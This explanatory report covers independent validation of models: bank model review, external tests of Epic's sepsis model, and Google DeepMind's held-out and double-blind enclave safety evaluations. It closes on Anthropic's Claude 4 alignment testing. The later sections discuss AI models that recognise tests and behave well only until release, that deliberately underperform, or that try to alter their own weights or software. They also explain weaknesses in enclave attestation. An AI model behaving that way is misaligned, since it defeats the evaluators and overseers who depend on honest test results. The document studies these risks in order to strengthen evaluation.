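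Validators can do much less to assess the conceptual soundness of a rented language model. With a credit formula, they can ask why it includes a borrower's income and what happens if they remove it. With a rented language model, they can vary the application and see how the summary changes, but they usually cannot examine the training data or explain why the model left out a debt. For cases where the usual validation tools are unavailable, the 2011 guidance reasonably advised paying even more attention to a model's limitations and telling senior managers about them before they rely on it.

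### Is independent validation worth the money?

There is little public evidence that independent validation makes bank models more accurate. Banks rarely publish their validation reports, so outsiders cannot count the faults that validators find or see what happened afterwards. Comparing banks would not resolve the question either, because those with the largest validation departments also tend to have the most complicated models. The JPMorgan case became famous and led to a Senate report because validation failed, but the public usually doesn't hear about bad models that validators stop.

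Supervisors could learn more than anyone else about whether full reviews make models more accurate, because they can see confidential reports from many banks. They could compare the later accuracy of models that received a full review with that of similar models that received a light one. A bank could run its own small experiment by randomly choosing which of its low-risk models get a full review.

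Practitioners mostly complain about the cost. Hughes (2019), in *Model Validation Need Not Be a Blood Sport*, calls the usual cycle of building and validating "expensive and taxing". Validators often specialize in one type of model, and CU Management, a magazine for credit union executives, notes that a bank may have only six months of work a year for such a specialist. At small institutions, the few people who understand models often have to do several jobs. The usual reply is that banks can scale the effort to the risk, which both versions of the guidance allow. A small lender can also hire a validator for a few weeks, or have its developers run the tests and pay an outsider to review them.

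Delay is a fair objection to validation when the old model is clearly worse. A bank that waits three months to replace a failing fraud detector may lose more to fraud than it saves by checking the new one. The new guidance's exception for urgent needs makes sense in such cases, especially if the bank can run both models side by side and switch back quickly. The exception is harder to justify when the new model's main benefit is a lower risk figure for the people who requested the model.

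Validation can also become a formality that produces long reports nobody uses. Crowe's *Build Value and Insight From Model Validation Activities* argues that good validation has benefits beyond satisfying regulators, such as a clearer picture of the bank's risks, but Crowe is a consultancy with an interest in saying so. Banks could make a more convincing case by tracking how many models their validators rejected, how many conditions they imposed, and how many of those conditions the model owners met on time. JPMorgan's automation plan would have appeared in such a record as an unmet condition.

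Hughes describes the opposite failing, in which validators object too much. When Hughes's team had to settle a dispute between a bank's developers and its validators, Hughes told the team to have the courage to pass the model unless it was obviously flawed, because a reviewer can always find something to quibble with. Hughes would rather have independent teams build competing models, which gives each team a reason to look for the other's mistakes. Large disagreements between the models also show where to look for those mistakes.

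In January 2012, JPMorgan had two risk models, and one estimated twice as much risk as the other. The bank chose the one with the lower estimate without finding out why they differed. A second model helps only if someone with no stake in the result has to explain the difference before the bank can switch models.

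## The Epic sepsis model: a developer's figures and a hospital's

By 2021, hundreds of US hospitals were using a model from Epic to predict sepsis, but no outsider had adequately evaluated it. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about a third of patients who die in US hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague.

Epic Systems, whose software keeps the medical records at more than half of US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. Researchers had already published many sepsis models, but few hospitals adopted them. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* explains that record-software companies largely filled this gap because they could put a warning into a program that staff already used. Epic's model calculated a risk score for each patient every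 15 minutes from the data in the record. Epic chose the inputs and gave them the same fixed weights at every hospital, but each hospital could set the score that triggered an alert.

### Measuring a warning system

Epic described the model's accuracy with the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

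Suppose two of seven patients develop sepsis, with scores of 9 and 3, and the other five score 7, 5, 4, 2 and 1. Pairing each patient who develops sepsis with each who doesn't gives ten pairs. The patient with 9 outranks all five patients without sepsis and the patient with 3 outranks two of them, so the AUC is 7/10, or 0.70.

If the hospital sets the alert threshold at 6, staff receive two alerts and one is right. Sensitivity, the share of sepsis patients who trigger an alert, is 50%. Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are right, is also 50%. If the hospital lowers the threshold to 3, staff receive five alerts, including one for each of the two sepsis patients, so sensitivity rises to 100% and positive predictive value falls to 40%. The AUC is still 0.70 because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

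Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, measured 0.63 at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. An external validation tests a model on people or places that played no part in building it. This one covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalisations, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, between December 2018 and October 2019.

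With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18% of the total. It caught 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so even if staff had looked only at each patient's first alert, they would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Flagging 18% of hospitalisations at random would have caught 18% of the sepsis cases, and 7% of the flagged hospitalisations would have involved sepsis.

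Most of the 843 correct alerts would not have sped up treatment much, because only 183 concerned patients who had not received antibiotics in time. The model gave one useful warning for every 38 hospitalisations it flagged.

### Why the two figures differ

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Hospitals choose their own thresholds, and a lower one would have caught more than 33% of cases. It would not have changed the AUC of 0.63, which is calculated across all thresholds.

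Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, accepted that Epic had not made an error. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports his explanation that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of the US health agencies and left out alerts that came after a clinician had already acted.

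Timing matters because the model's inputs included antibiotics. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture and antibiotics, the orders enter the record and the score rises. The model then appears to have predicted what the doctor already suspected. This is a kind of leak, though it comes through the patient's record rather than through test questions in the training data.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, also at Michigan, measured how much this matters among 77,000 adult patients. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.87 when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay. The AUC fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they counted only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

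Independent researchers produced the AUC of 0.87, which is higher than any figure Epic had reported. They then got a figure close to chance from the same model at the same hospital by changing only which scores they counted. Some of the drop would occur with any model, because sepsis is harder to predict earlier. But a hospital buys an early warning system to catch cases its doctors don't yet suspect, so the lower figures are the relevant ones.

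Differences between hospitals' patients could also explain much of the gap. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the original model at four health systems, using the same definition and method for all four. The AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, a spread about as large as the gap between Epic's best figure and Michigan's.

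Epic's test and the 2021 Michigan test differed in patients, sepsis definition, timing and evaluator, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the gap between their results. Timing and patients could each account for most of it. No similar evidence shows that the evaluator's independence changed the measurement itself. Independence probably mattered more in choosing what to measure, because Michigan's researchers had a reason to ask whether doctors learned anything new from the alert.

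### The second version

Epic released a second version in 2022. Epic still chooses the type of model and its inputs, but each hospital can now train the model on its own past patients. Hospitals therefore do part of the configuring, and they need to test the result on held-out records.

Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, did this well. It trained the model on about 250,000 patient encounters from early 2023 and tested it on 198,494 encounters from 2024, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). The software stored the scores without showing them to clinicians, which kept alerts from distorting the results. Sepsis-3, the most common research definition, requires signs of organ failure along with a culture and antibiotics. If an alert led a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics,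 it could help the patient meet that definition, and the model would then get credit for predicting the case.

The definition of sepsis also affected the AUC in this study. With the same model, patients and evaluators, the AUC was 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's quality rules, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the surveillance definition of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 depending on the definition.

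The four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues had also trained the second version on their own patients. The researchers used Sepsis-3 and set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the cases they counted:

| Health system | AUC | Threshold needed | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
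| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The second version beat the first at every site. The last column shows a weakness that the AUC doesn't reflect. The model isn't reliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. If the model gives no usable warning for those patients, its sensitivity at Michigan is about 42% instead of 60%.

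The new model also seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors often order when they suspect sepsis), the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found no drop under Sepsis-3 when they stopped counting scores at the first culture or antibiotic order, but the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they stopped at the first lactate order. They still concluded that performance did not significantly worsen before doctors recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with the lactate result.

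False alarms remain a problem. At the four health systems, staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours. The count depends heavily on whether researchers judge each score separately or judge a whole hospital stay by its highest score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* examines this choice. At Michigan, 13% of alerts were right when the researchers judged whole stays, but only about 2% were right when they judged each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours.

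Epic's own figures for the second version have held up. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, and outside researchers found generally slightly higher values, 0.82 to 0.92 at the four health systems and 0.89 at Mass General Brigham. This time Epic and the outside researchers used the same definition. That may not be the only reason their figures agree, because training the model on local patients also prevents some of the performance loss that usually occurs when a model moves to a new hospital.

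It is less clear whether the alerts save lives. Dutta and colleagues cite one study in which the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts from the original model. But that study compared patients before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. If staff noticed and recorded more mild cases, the death rate would fall even if treatment had not improved.

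The first multicentre external validation of the model's second version appeared in February 2026, over three years after that version's release. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were already using the second version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original.

### Do independent evaluators find lower scores?

Reviews of many models can show whether independence usually matters, which a single model can't. In *External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent* (2015), Siontis and colleagues followed 127 newly published medical prediction models. Only 32 had been externally validated, 22 of them by entirely different authors.

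The AUC usually fell on new patients. The median drop was 0.04 when some of the original authors took part and 0.05 when none did. Nineteen models lost at least 0.03, and none gained that much. Moving to new patients therefore accounted for most of the drop, and the absence of the original authors was associated with only another 0.01. Independent teams may have chosen less similar patients or different kinds of models, which could explain even that small difference.

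*Empirical evidence of the impact of study characteristics* (Damen, Debray and colleagues, 2019) covers 224 external validations of ten well-known models. Independent investigators found higher accuracy than the developers did for three of the models and lower accuracy for five. Accuracy varied more consistently with the mix of patients and the definition of the outcome. For example, validations whose rules for including patients matched the original study's had higher AUCs than those with narrower rules, a difference comparable to 0.74 against 0.70. But many of the studies were poorly reported, and there were too few to separate these influences.

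Forensic psychiatry offers stronger evidence of bias. Psychiatrists and psychologists use checklists to judge whether a prisoner or patient is likely to offend again. A 2013 meta-analysis pooled 104 samples from 83 studies of nine such tools, covering 30,165 people. The tool's designers co-wrote the research on 12 of the samples.

The analysis measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds of a moderate or high rating among people who later offended divided by the odds among those who didn't. The ratio was 6.22 in the designers' studies and 3.08 in the independent ones. If a tool gave a moderate or high rating to half of the people who didn't offend again, it would give that rating to 86% of those who did at a ratio of 6.22, and to 75% at a ratio of 3.08.

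There are innocent explanations. Designers may train raters better and follow the manual more closely, or they may test a tool on the kind of people they built it for. Researchers may also leave disappointing results about their own tools unpublished. When the analysts adjusted for the type of offence and the samples' age and ethnic mix, the estimated effect stayed about the same size but was no longer statistically significant.

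The result also depended on how the analysts classified people rated as moderate risk. When they counted these people as low risk instead of high risk, they found no clear difference between designers and outsiders. The doubling also rests on only 12 samples from designers, so it is a reason to suspect bias but not a reliable estimate of its size. The lack of disclosure was a clearer failing, because none of the 25 studies by a tool's designers or translators declared that interest.

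### Validation at the hospital that uses the model

A hospital can't rely on another hospital's results, even for the same model. In the four-system study, Emory needed a threshold of 37 to catch 60% of cases and Michigan needed 14. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60%. Wong and colleagues advise every health system to test the model on its own patients, limit repeated alerts, and plan how staff will sort true alerts from false ones.

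The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, issued broader voluntary guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health organisations and technology companies. The guidance advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested an AI tool and to keep monitoring it once it is in use. In a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association, only 61% of hospitals using predictive models said they had checked accuracy on their own data, and 44% said they had checked for bias. Hospitals that belonged to a larger system or had healthier finances were more likely to run these checks.

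A hospital can test a sepsis model without access to its code by running it silently for several months and storing every score with its time. Before looking at the results, clinicians who did not choose or train the model should decide what counts as sepsis and when a warning would come too late to be useful. An analyst then discards scores recorded after that point, counts the cases the model caught and missed, and works out how many alerts each ward would receive. The hospital should choose its alert threshold using data from one period, test it on data from the next, and repeat the test after any update to the model.

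Small hospitals have fewer sepsis cases to test a model on. Mass General Brigham's two smallest hospitals together recorded 102 cases under Sepsis-3 in five and a half months, or about 50 each. With 50 cases and a true sensitivity of 60%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. Fifty cases are therefore enough to distinguish a model that catches 60% of cases from one that catches 33%, but not from one that catches 70%. Collecting 200 cases at one of these hospitals would halve the margin but take nearly two years.

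Several small hospitals could gather enough cases sooner by agreeing on one definition and combining their results. They wouldn't have to exchange patient records. The four health systems in the 2026 study each analysed their own data and pooled only the results. A hospital with 50 cases could also have a doctor or nurse read all 50 records and a random sample of false alarms, to see whether the alert would have changed anyone's treatment. If it has no analyst, it could pay a university or a larger hospital to do the counting.

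A hospital that can't do even this may still be better off using the second version than going without it, since Wong and colleagues say it outperforms simpler scores that many clinicians use. The hospital should tell staff that most alerts will be false, and from the first week it can count how many alerts lead to treatment that staff hadn't already started.

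## Google DeepMind: a separate internal test team and a sealed outside test

A hospital can run a sepsis model silently on its own patients before relying on it, but few companies that rent a language model could test whether it helps people build weapons, so they mostly depend on the developer's safety tests. Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, has people outside the model development team run some of these tests and hides the prompts from that team. In August 2026 it also let two outside organisations test a Gemini model with prompts that Google was not supposed to be able to read.

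### Development and assurance evaluations

Google DeepMind introduced Gemini in 2023 and divided its internal safety tests into development evaluations and assurance evaluations. Google uses the development evaluations to improve the model during training. It collects requests that made a model break its safety policies and uses them to teach the model better answers.

Assurance evaluations inform release decisions. A group outside the model development team runs them, usually at the end of a training run or another milestone. The prompts are "strictly held out", and only "high-level insights" go back into training.

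For the first Gemini models, both kinds of test used text prompts from the same source. Human testers collected requests that might draw out a harmful answer, and a language model generated many more from them, in 12 languages. People filtered and rewrote the results, and Google then split them into a development set and an assurance set. Automatic classifiers and human raters graded the answers. Google tested the model by itself, without the safety filters that its products add.

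Because the two sets have a common origin, comparing the model's results on them would be a good check for overfitting, much like comparing Kaggle's public and private scores. Suppose a model breaks the policies on 3% of the development prompts and 6% of the assurance prompts. With 1,000 prompts in each set, chance would rarely produce that gap, so the developers probably fixed the model's responses to particular requests without making it much safer in general. Google's account of the first Gemini models doesn't include this comparison. It reports, without figures, that violations had fallen over time and that medical advice and harassment had the most room for improvement.

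Because the two sets have a common origin, both lack any kind of harmful request that neither the testers nor the language model thought of. A model could therefore do well on both sets while handling such requests badly. Google tries to find these gaps by having internal specialists attack the models without a fixed script and having outside experts design their own tests and report the results.

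The split also doesn't provide a second opinion on what counts as harmful, because Google uses the same safety policies to steer training and to judge whether a model is ready for launch. During training, it gave a language model versions of the policy text and had it revise answers to comply. If the policy omits a harm, the model may not learn to avoid it, and the assurance test won't penalise the model for it. This is the same problem as in the example of the twenty silent customers, and hiding the test prompts doesn't solve it.

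### What a high-level finding can reveal

Telling developers that a model handles harassment badly is useful and fairly safe. They can collect more training examples about harassment, and because they haven't seen the held-out prompts, they have to improve the model's behaviour across the whole topic.

Google's early image tests led to this kind of improvement. The first models sometimes broke the safety policies when given adversarial images and questions. Google had found that text-only safety training did little for requests that combined text and images, so it made training data for those. Later models did notably better on the same tests. Google didn't report the development and assurance results separately, so readers can't tell how much of the gain carried over to prompts the developers had never seen.

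Even broad findings gradually reveal more about the prompts if the same ones remain in use for years. Suppose the testers say after each release whether the model got better, got worse or stayed the same in each of 12 policy areas. That gives about 19 bits of feedback per release, or 190 bits over ten releases, almost as much as the 20 exact scores in the ImageNet section's example. With 2,000 prompts, the worst-case margin of error would grow from 3 points to about 18. The experience of ImageNet and Kaggle suggests that the actual increase would be far smaller. Google could reduce it further by using more prompts or regularly replacing some.

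Repeated attempts at a pass mark could do more harm. Suppose Google would release a model only if it broke the policies on at most 5% of 1,000 held-out prompts. A model with a true rate of 5.5% would pass by luck about 27% of the time. If the developers submitted four versions with that true rate, each tested on different prompts, the chance that at least one passed would be about 70%. The chance would be lower if all four faced the same prompts, because their results would be correlated. Requiring a version that passed to pass again on unused prompts would cut the 70% to about 19%.

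### Who sees the results

For the first Gemini models, Google DeepMind's Responsible Development and Innovation team wrote an assessment of each model's benefits and risks, and the company's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed it. A separate Google team assessed products such as the Gemini chatbot before launch. These assessments and the assurance results informed the decision to release.

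All of these people work for Google. The testers have some distance from the developers, but outsiders can't tell from job titles whether the testers have the influence that banking supervisors require for effective challenge. JPMorgan had a separate group too, and that was not enough. To judge Google's system, an outsider would want to know how many versions went through the assurance tests, how often the council delayed a release, and whether it ever released a model against the testers' advice.

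Outsiders had even less information in early 2025, when Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a model card, the document in which it describes a model's limitations and safety results. When Fortune (2025) asked about this in April, a spokesperson said that Google had run both development and assurance evaluations before release and that more information was "forthcoming".

After the card appeared, Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance, told Fortune that it lacked key safety results, which suggested that Google hadn't finished testing. He also offered a more innocent explanation, that Google might be withholding results until the model was available to all its users. Nobody outside Google could tell which explanation was right. The assurance tests may have worked as intended inside the company, but the public got no evidence from them.

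Google's reports have since become more detailed. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares what three developers disclosed about chemical and biological tests, and counts the later Gemini 2.5 Pro report among the most detailed of that spring. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025), Google DeepMind promised more essential information than in earlier cards.

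Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers misuse and loss of control in separate chapters. It compares the model with Critical Capability Levels, the thresholds that Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets for each type of severe risk. The parts on weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation each have a section on independent external testing. The part on weapons also covers whether the model recognised that it was being tested or deliberately underperformed. Hiding the prompts from the developers can't rule out either behaviour, because the model still has to read them.

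Outsiders can also find problems without any secret prompts. *Lessons from External Review of a Frontier AI Safety Case* describes an outside group's review of a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. The reviewers raised substantive new concerns. The company clarified what its main claim meant before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end, but was otherwise hardly involved.

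### Why outside evaluators wanted a sealed box

To test a closed model, an outside evaluator usually has to send its prompts to the developer's servers, where the developer can read them. Scale AI did this with its private arithmetic questions. The developer could instead give the evaluator the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, but would risk someone copying them. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no developer that has given an outsider a frontier model's weights just to protect a benchmark.

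Evaluators have instead relied on contracts and on developers' promises not to log prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says that such safeguards have long kept prompts confidential, but Google wanted technical protection as well. Trask and colleagues are more worried about accidents. A promise not to keep the prompts doesn't help if an engineer forgets to switch off a log and someone later adds its contents to the training data.

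Google calls its solution double-blind evaluation. In a double-blind medical trial, neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the real treatment. In Google's version, the developer can't see the prompts and the evaluator can't see the weights. Unlike Chatbot Arena, the design doesn't hide the model's identity from the people who grade its answers.

### How an enclave works

A secure enclave is a computing environment that even the computer's owner can't look into. When the enclave starts, the processor creates a new encryption key and uses it to scramble everything in the enclave's memory. The key never leaves the hardware, and the processor destroys it when the enclave stops. A technician at the data centre who copied the memory would get only scrambled data.

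Even with encrypted memory, the evaluator needs to know which program is running, because the program could send every prompt to Google. Remote attestation provides this information.

As each layer of software loads, the enclave computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the software. The processor signs a report listing these fingerprints with a private key derived from secrets burned into the chip. The chip's manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone confirm the signature came from a genuine chip. The evaluator supplies a random number for the enclave to include in the report, so that nobody can replay an old one. The evaluator then compares the fingerprints with those of the software it expects, and sends its prompts only if they all match.

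A fingerprint shows that the software hasn't changed, but someone still has to check that it is harmless. Ideally all the source code is public, so that anyone can read it, rebuild the software and get the same fingerprint. The lowest layers are an exception. Intel and AMD keep the code built into their processors secret, so users have to trust them.

Google doesn't want to show outsiders the code that runs Gemini, and an evaluator may want to hide how it grades answers. Trask and colleagues propose that each side black out the secret parts of its code. A program then checks that those parts use only approved operations that can't send data anywhere, such as adding two arrays of numbers. The evaluator doesn't learn how Google combined the operations, but it knows that none of them can leak a prompt.

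### The test, step by step

OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, develops PySyft, the software that coordinates the two sides. A test goes like this:

1. Google prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares its prompts and any grading code.
2. One side starts the enclave on a cloud service and pays for it. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
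3. Each side asks the enclave for its signed fingerprints and checks them.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, the two sides exchange mock versions of the model and the test.
5. Google uploads the weights and the evaluator uploads the prompts, both over encrypted connections.
6. Each side reads the parts of the other's code that are not blacked out, and approves the run.
7. The enclave puts the prompts to the model and sends the results to whichever side the two agreed on beforehand.

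OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a 2024 trial in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tested GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, on five rows of a public biology dataset. The trial showed that the software worked, but neither side had any confidential material at risk.

In a 2026 pilot, Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its smaller models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested it with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. (Trask and colleagues give the benchmark's version as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another.) The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed and covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute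 ran a second test with its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

The AVERI test ran on Google's cloud, using an Intel processor with encrypted memory and one NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's answers, which its staff then graded. According to OpenMined, Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers in either test, and neither evaluator could see the weights.

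The technical report gives no scores, so it shows that such a test is possible but not how safe the model was. It puts the computing overhead at less than 5%, a figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article rather than from the pilot. Trask and colleagues say that computing is no longer the main obstacle and that legal agreements and code review took far more coordination. They hope standard procedures will eventually remove most of that work.

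### How much AVERI still had to trust Google

An enclave's guarantees hold unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer collude to break them. Most customers can reasonably assume they won't, because their data would be of little use to the cloud company. In the pilot, however, the cloud company had also built the model under test and could have used the prompts to improve the model's score on the next test.

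AVERI also had to trust Google in ways that the design is meant to avoid. Ideally, each side would verify the attestation report for itself, without relying on a central service, but in the pilot Google's services signed and verified the report. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical fingerprint, because each build includes private signing keys.

The most serious gap was in the code that ran Gemini. Rewriting it to use only public libraries would have taken too much engineering work, so neither AVERI's inspection nor the approved-list check could cover all of it. Google told AVERI, which accepted the arrangement. But this code most needed checking, because it had to read the prompts to answer them. Trask and colleagues' term "cryptographic guarantees" is therefore too strong for the pilot. It seems very unlikely that Google hid a way to copy the prompts,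 as it had little to gain from cheating on a test of an older model, but the enclave was meant to protect the prompts without anyone having to rely on Google's motives.

Another company could take over the verification. When NCC Group (2025), a security firm, reviewed Google's enclave service, the set-up it examined used an attestation service run by Intel instead of Google. An evaluator could ask for the same arrangement. The review found no major vulnerabilities.

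Even a correct attestation can miss a problem. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them severe, in a different enclave system built by Meta. In one case, the system loaded some settings after taking the fingerprint. An insider at Meta could have used those settings to make it load malicious code, and users would still have seen the correct fingerprint.

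All the organisations that have described the pilot took part in it. Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, including the lead author, who is also affiliated with OpenMined. Google was also an early funder of OpenMined. The report openly describes the weaknesses, which is reassuring, but a security firm with no role in the project should examine the next version.

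### Is it the model that customers use?

As with Maverick on Chatbot Arena, the tested model may differ from the public one. Attestation covers the software but doesn't show that the weights inside the enclave are the ones Google's customers use. Small differences can also arise without trickery, for example when the hardware changes. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* says Google trained the model on its own processors, whereas the enclave had an NVIDIA processor.

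An evaluator could check this by sending several hundred harmless questions to both the model in the enclave and the public service, with randomness set as low as possible. If the answers rarely match, the evaluator should find out why before publishing a score. This wouldn't reveal any of the secret prompts.

The pilot came too late to affect the model's release. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a card for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite dated September 2025 and cards for two newer Flash-Lite models dated March and July 2026, all before Google announced the pilot. Using an old model was a sensible way to try out new security software. For a test like this to inform a release, the evaluators would need the final version early enough to run it, and Google would have to be willing to wait for the result.

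### Secret prompts can still be familiar

AVERI's prompts were new to every model, which rules out direct contamination, but Google could have trained on similar ones. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the benchmark has 12,000 public practice prompts in each language, alongside 12,000 private ones for the official test. Training on similar items could raise the score without much wider improvement, as in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment.

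MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists both Google and Google DeepMind among the members of the working group on AI risk. The benchmark's definitions of hazards and violations came from such groups, in which AVERI also took part. The prompts were under strict non-disclosure agreements, and Trask and colleagues say they were "not shared broadly" with members. A developer that helps to define a violation has some influence over what the test leaves out, though it's reasonable for a developer to know the rules by which others will judge its model, and helping to write them is not cheating.

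An evaluator could test whether familiarity matters by running the public practice prompts and the private ones on the same model. Similar violation rates would be only weak reassurance, because training on the practice prompts could also help with private prompts of the same kind. The evaluator should therefore add different kinds of requests, such as conversations where someone works towards a harmful goal over twenty innocent-looking messages. The Singapore test is useful for a similar reason, because its prompts come from another institution and setting.

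A test made up entirely of harmful prompts also measures only part of what users want, because a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. When Google trained the first Gemini models, it noted that a refusal can be harmless without being helpful. A sealed test could include ordinary medical, legal and chemistry questions and count how many the model wrongly refuses.

### Larger models and agents

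Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Trask and colleagues say that frontier models are growing beyond a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, storing the weights of a trillion-parameter model would take 13 of those processors, and running it would take more memory. All the processors would have to attest their software and encrypt the data that passes between them. The pilot's sponsors plan to try this next. Because the pilot used only one processor, its low overhead may not hold for frontier models, which worry people most.

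Agents are also harder to test this way. A chat model only has to read a prompt and write an answer, but an agent may need a web browser, a code repository and other computers to connect to. Prompts could leak through any outside connection. The evaluator could put a whole simulated network inside the enclave, but then each side would have far more code to review.

Trask and colleagues suggest that enclaves could help with dangerous cybersecurity tests. If a model tried to alter its weights or the software around it, the fingerprint would no longer match and the enclave would shut down. They present this as speculation. The enclave they describe takes each fingerprint as the software loads, so it would also have to keep checking during the test to detect later changes. Even then, a model could misuse permissions it already had without changing any software.

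### Learning from a sealed test

When Google's own assurance group finds a serious failure, it can investigate with colleagues who have the model's weights and training data. AVERI had only the model's answers, so if the model gave dangerous advice in reply to one question and refused to answer a nearly identical one, AVERI could report the inconsistency but couldn't look inside the model for the cause.

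An evaluator may get even less than AVERI did, because in the general design the enclave can send out only overall scores. This would protect the model better but hide faults in the test. Anthropic's researcher could hardly have found the grading faults in CORE-Bench from the total score alone. An evaluator should insist on seeing the answers, as AVERI did, or at least a random sample of them.

Google has the opposite problem, since it can't fix failures it can't see. If its developers saw only a total score of, say, 4% violations, they would have almost no idea what to change. AVERI could give them a description of each type of failure, as Google's own assurance group does, and disclose a random tenth of the failed prompts. MLCommons would then have to replace those prompts. Disclosure should be well worth that effort for dangerous failures, especially if someone might discover the same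 weakness in a model that is already public.

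## Anthropic's alignment tests: when the same tests also guide training

Google DeepMind gives its developers one set of safety prompts and withholds another. Anthropic divided its alignment tests less strictly when it developed Claude 4 in 2025. These tests check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended rather than, for example, deceiving people or getting around restrictions to finish a task.

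According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), safety tests help the company decide whether a model is ready to deploy and what the next round of safety training should focus on. The same result can therefore help validate one version of a model and configure the next. Developers can't easily avoid this, because researchers find many of the worst behaviours by improvising and usually want to fix them once they've seen them.

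### The argument over Claude 4

The system card for Claude 4 is Anthropic's report on the model's tests and their results. According to it, staff ran the same tests on many snapshots, which are copies of the model saved during training, and used the results to guide further training. The writer nostalgebraist inferred that Anthropic had an unstated rule of training until a snapshot passed enough tests and then releasing it. Any model released under such a rule would pass enough tests, whether or not it was safe.

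If the developer tests enough snapshots, one may pass by luck, as in the earlier example of Google's repeated pass mark. Training can also correct the model's behaviour in the tested situations while leaving it unchanged in most others.

nostalgebraist described two kinds of unsafe model that would pass. One has learned to behave well only in situations like the tests. The other recognises tests and behaves well until its release. In either case, Anthropic's system card might have looked much the same.

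Two of the card's co-authors replied. One said that the alignment assessment was never a safety case, and that the case for releasing Claude Opus 4 rested mainly on the model being unable to cause a catastrophe even if it tried, together with safeguards against misuse. This co-author had felt nervous while writing the assessment and wanted to give readers enough information to decide whether they should be nervous too.

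The same co-author said that in most of the assessment, researchers and automated tools searched for inputs that made the model behave badly, changing their methods as they went, rather than using a fixed list of questions. The co-author conceded that this doesn't remove the problem, because a developer could train a model until the developer's best searchers found nothing. The model would then be fitted to the searchers instead of to a list of questions.

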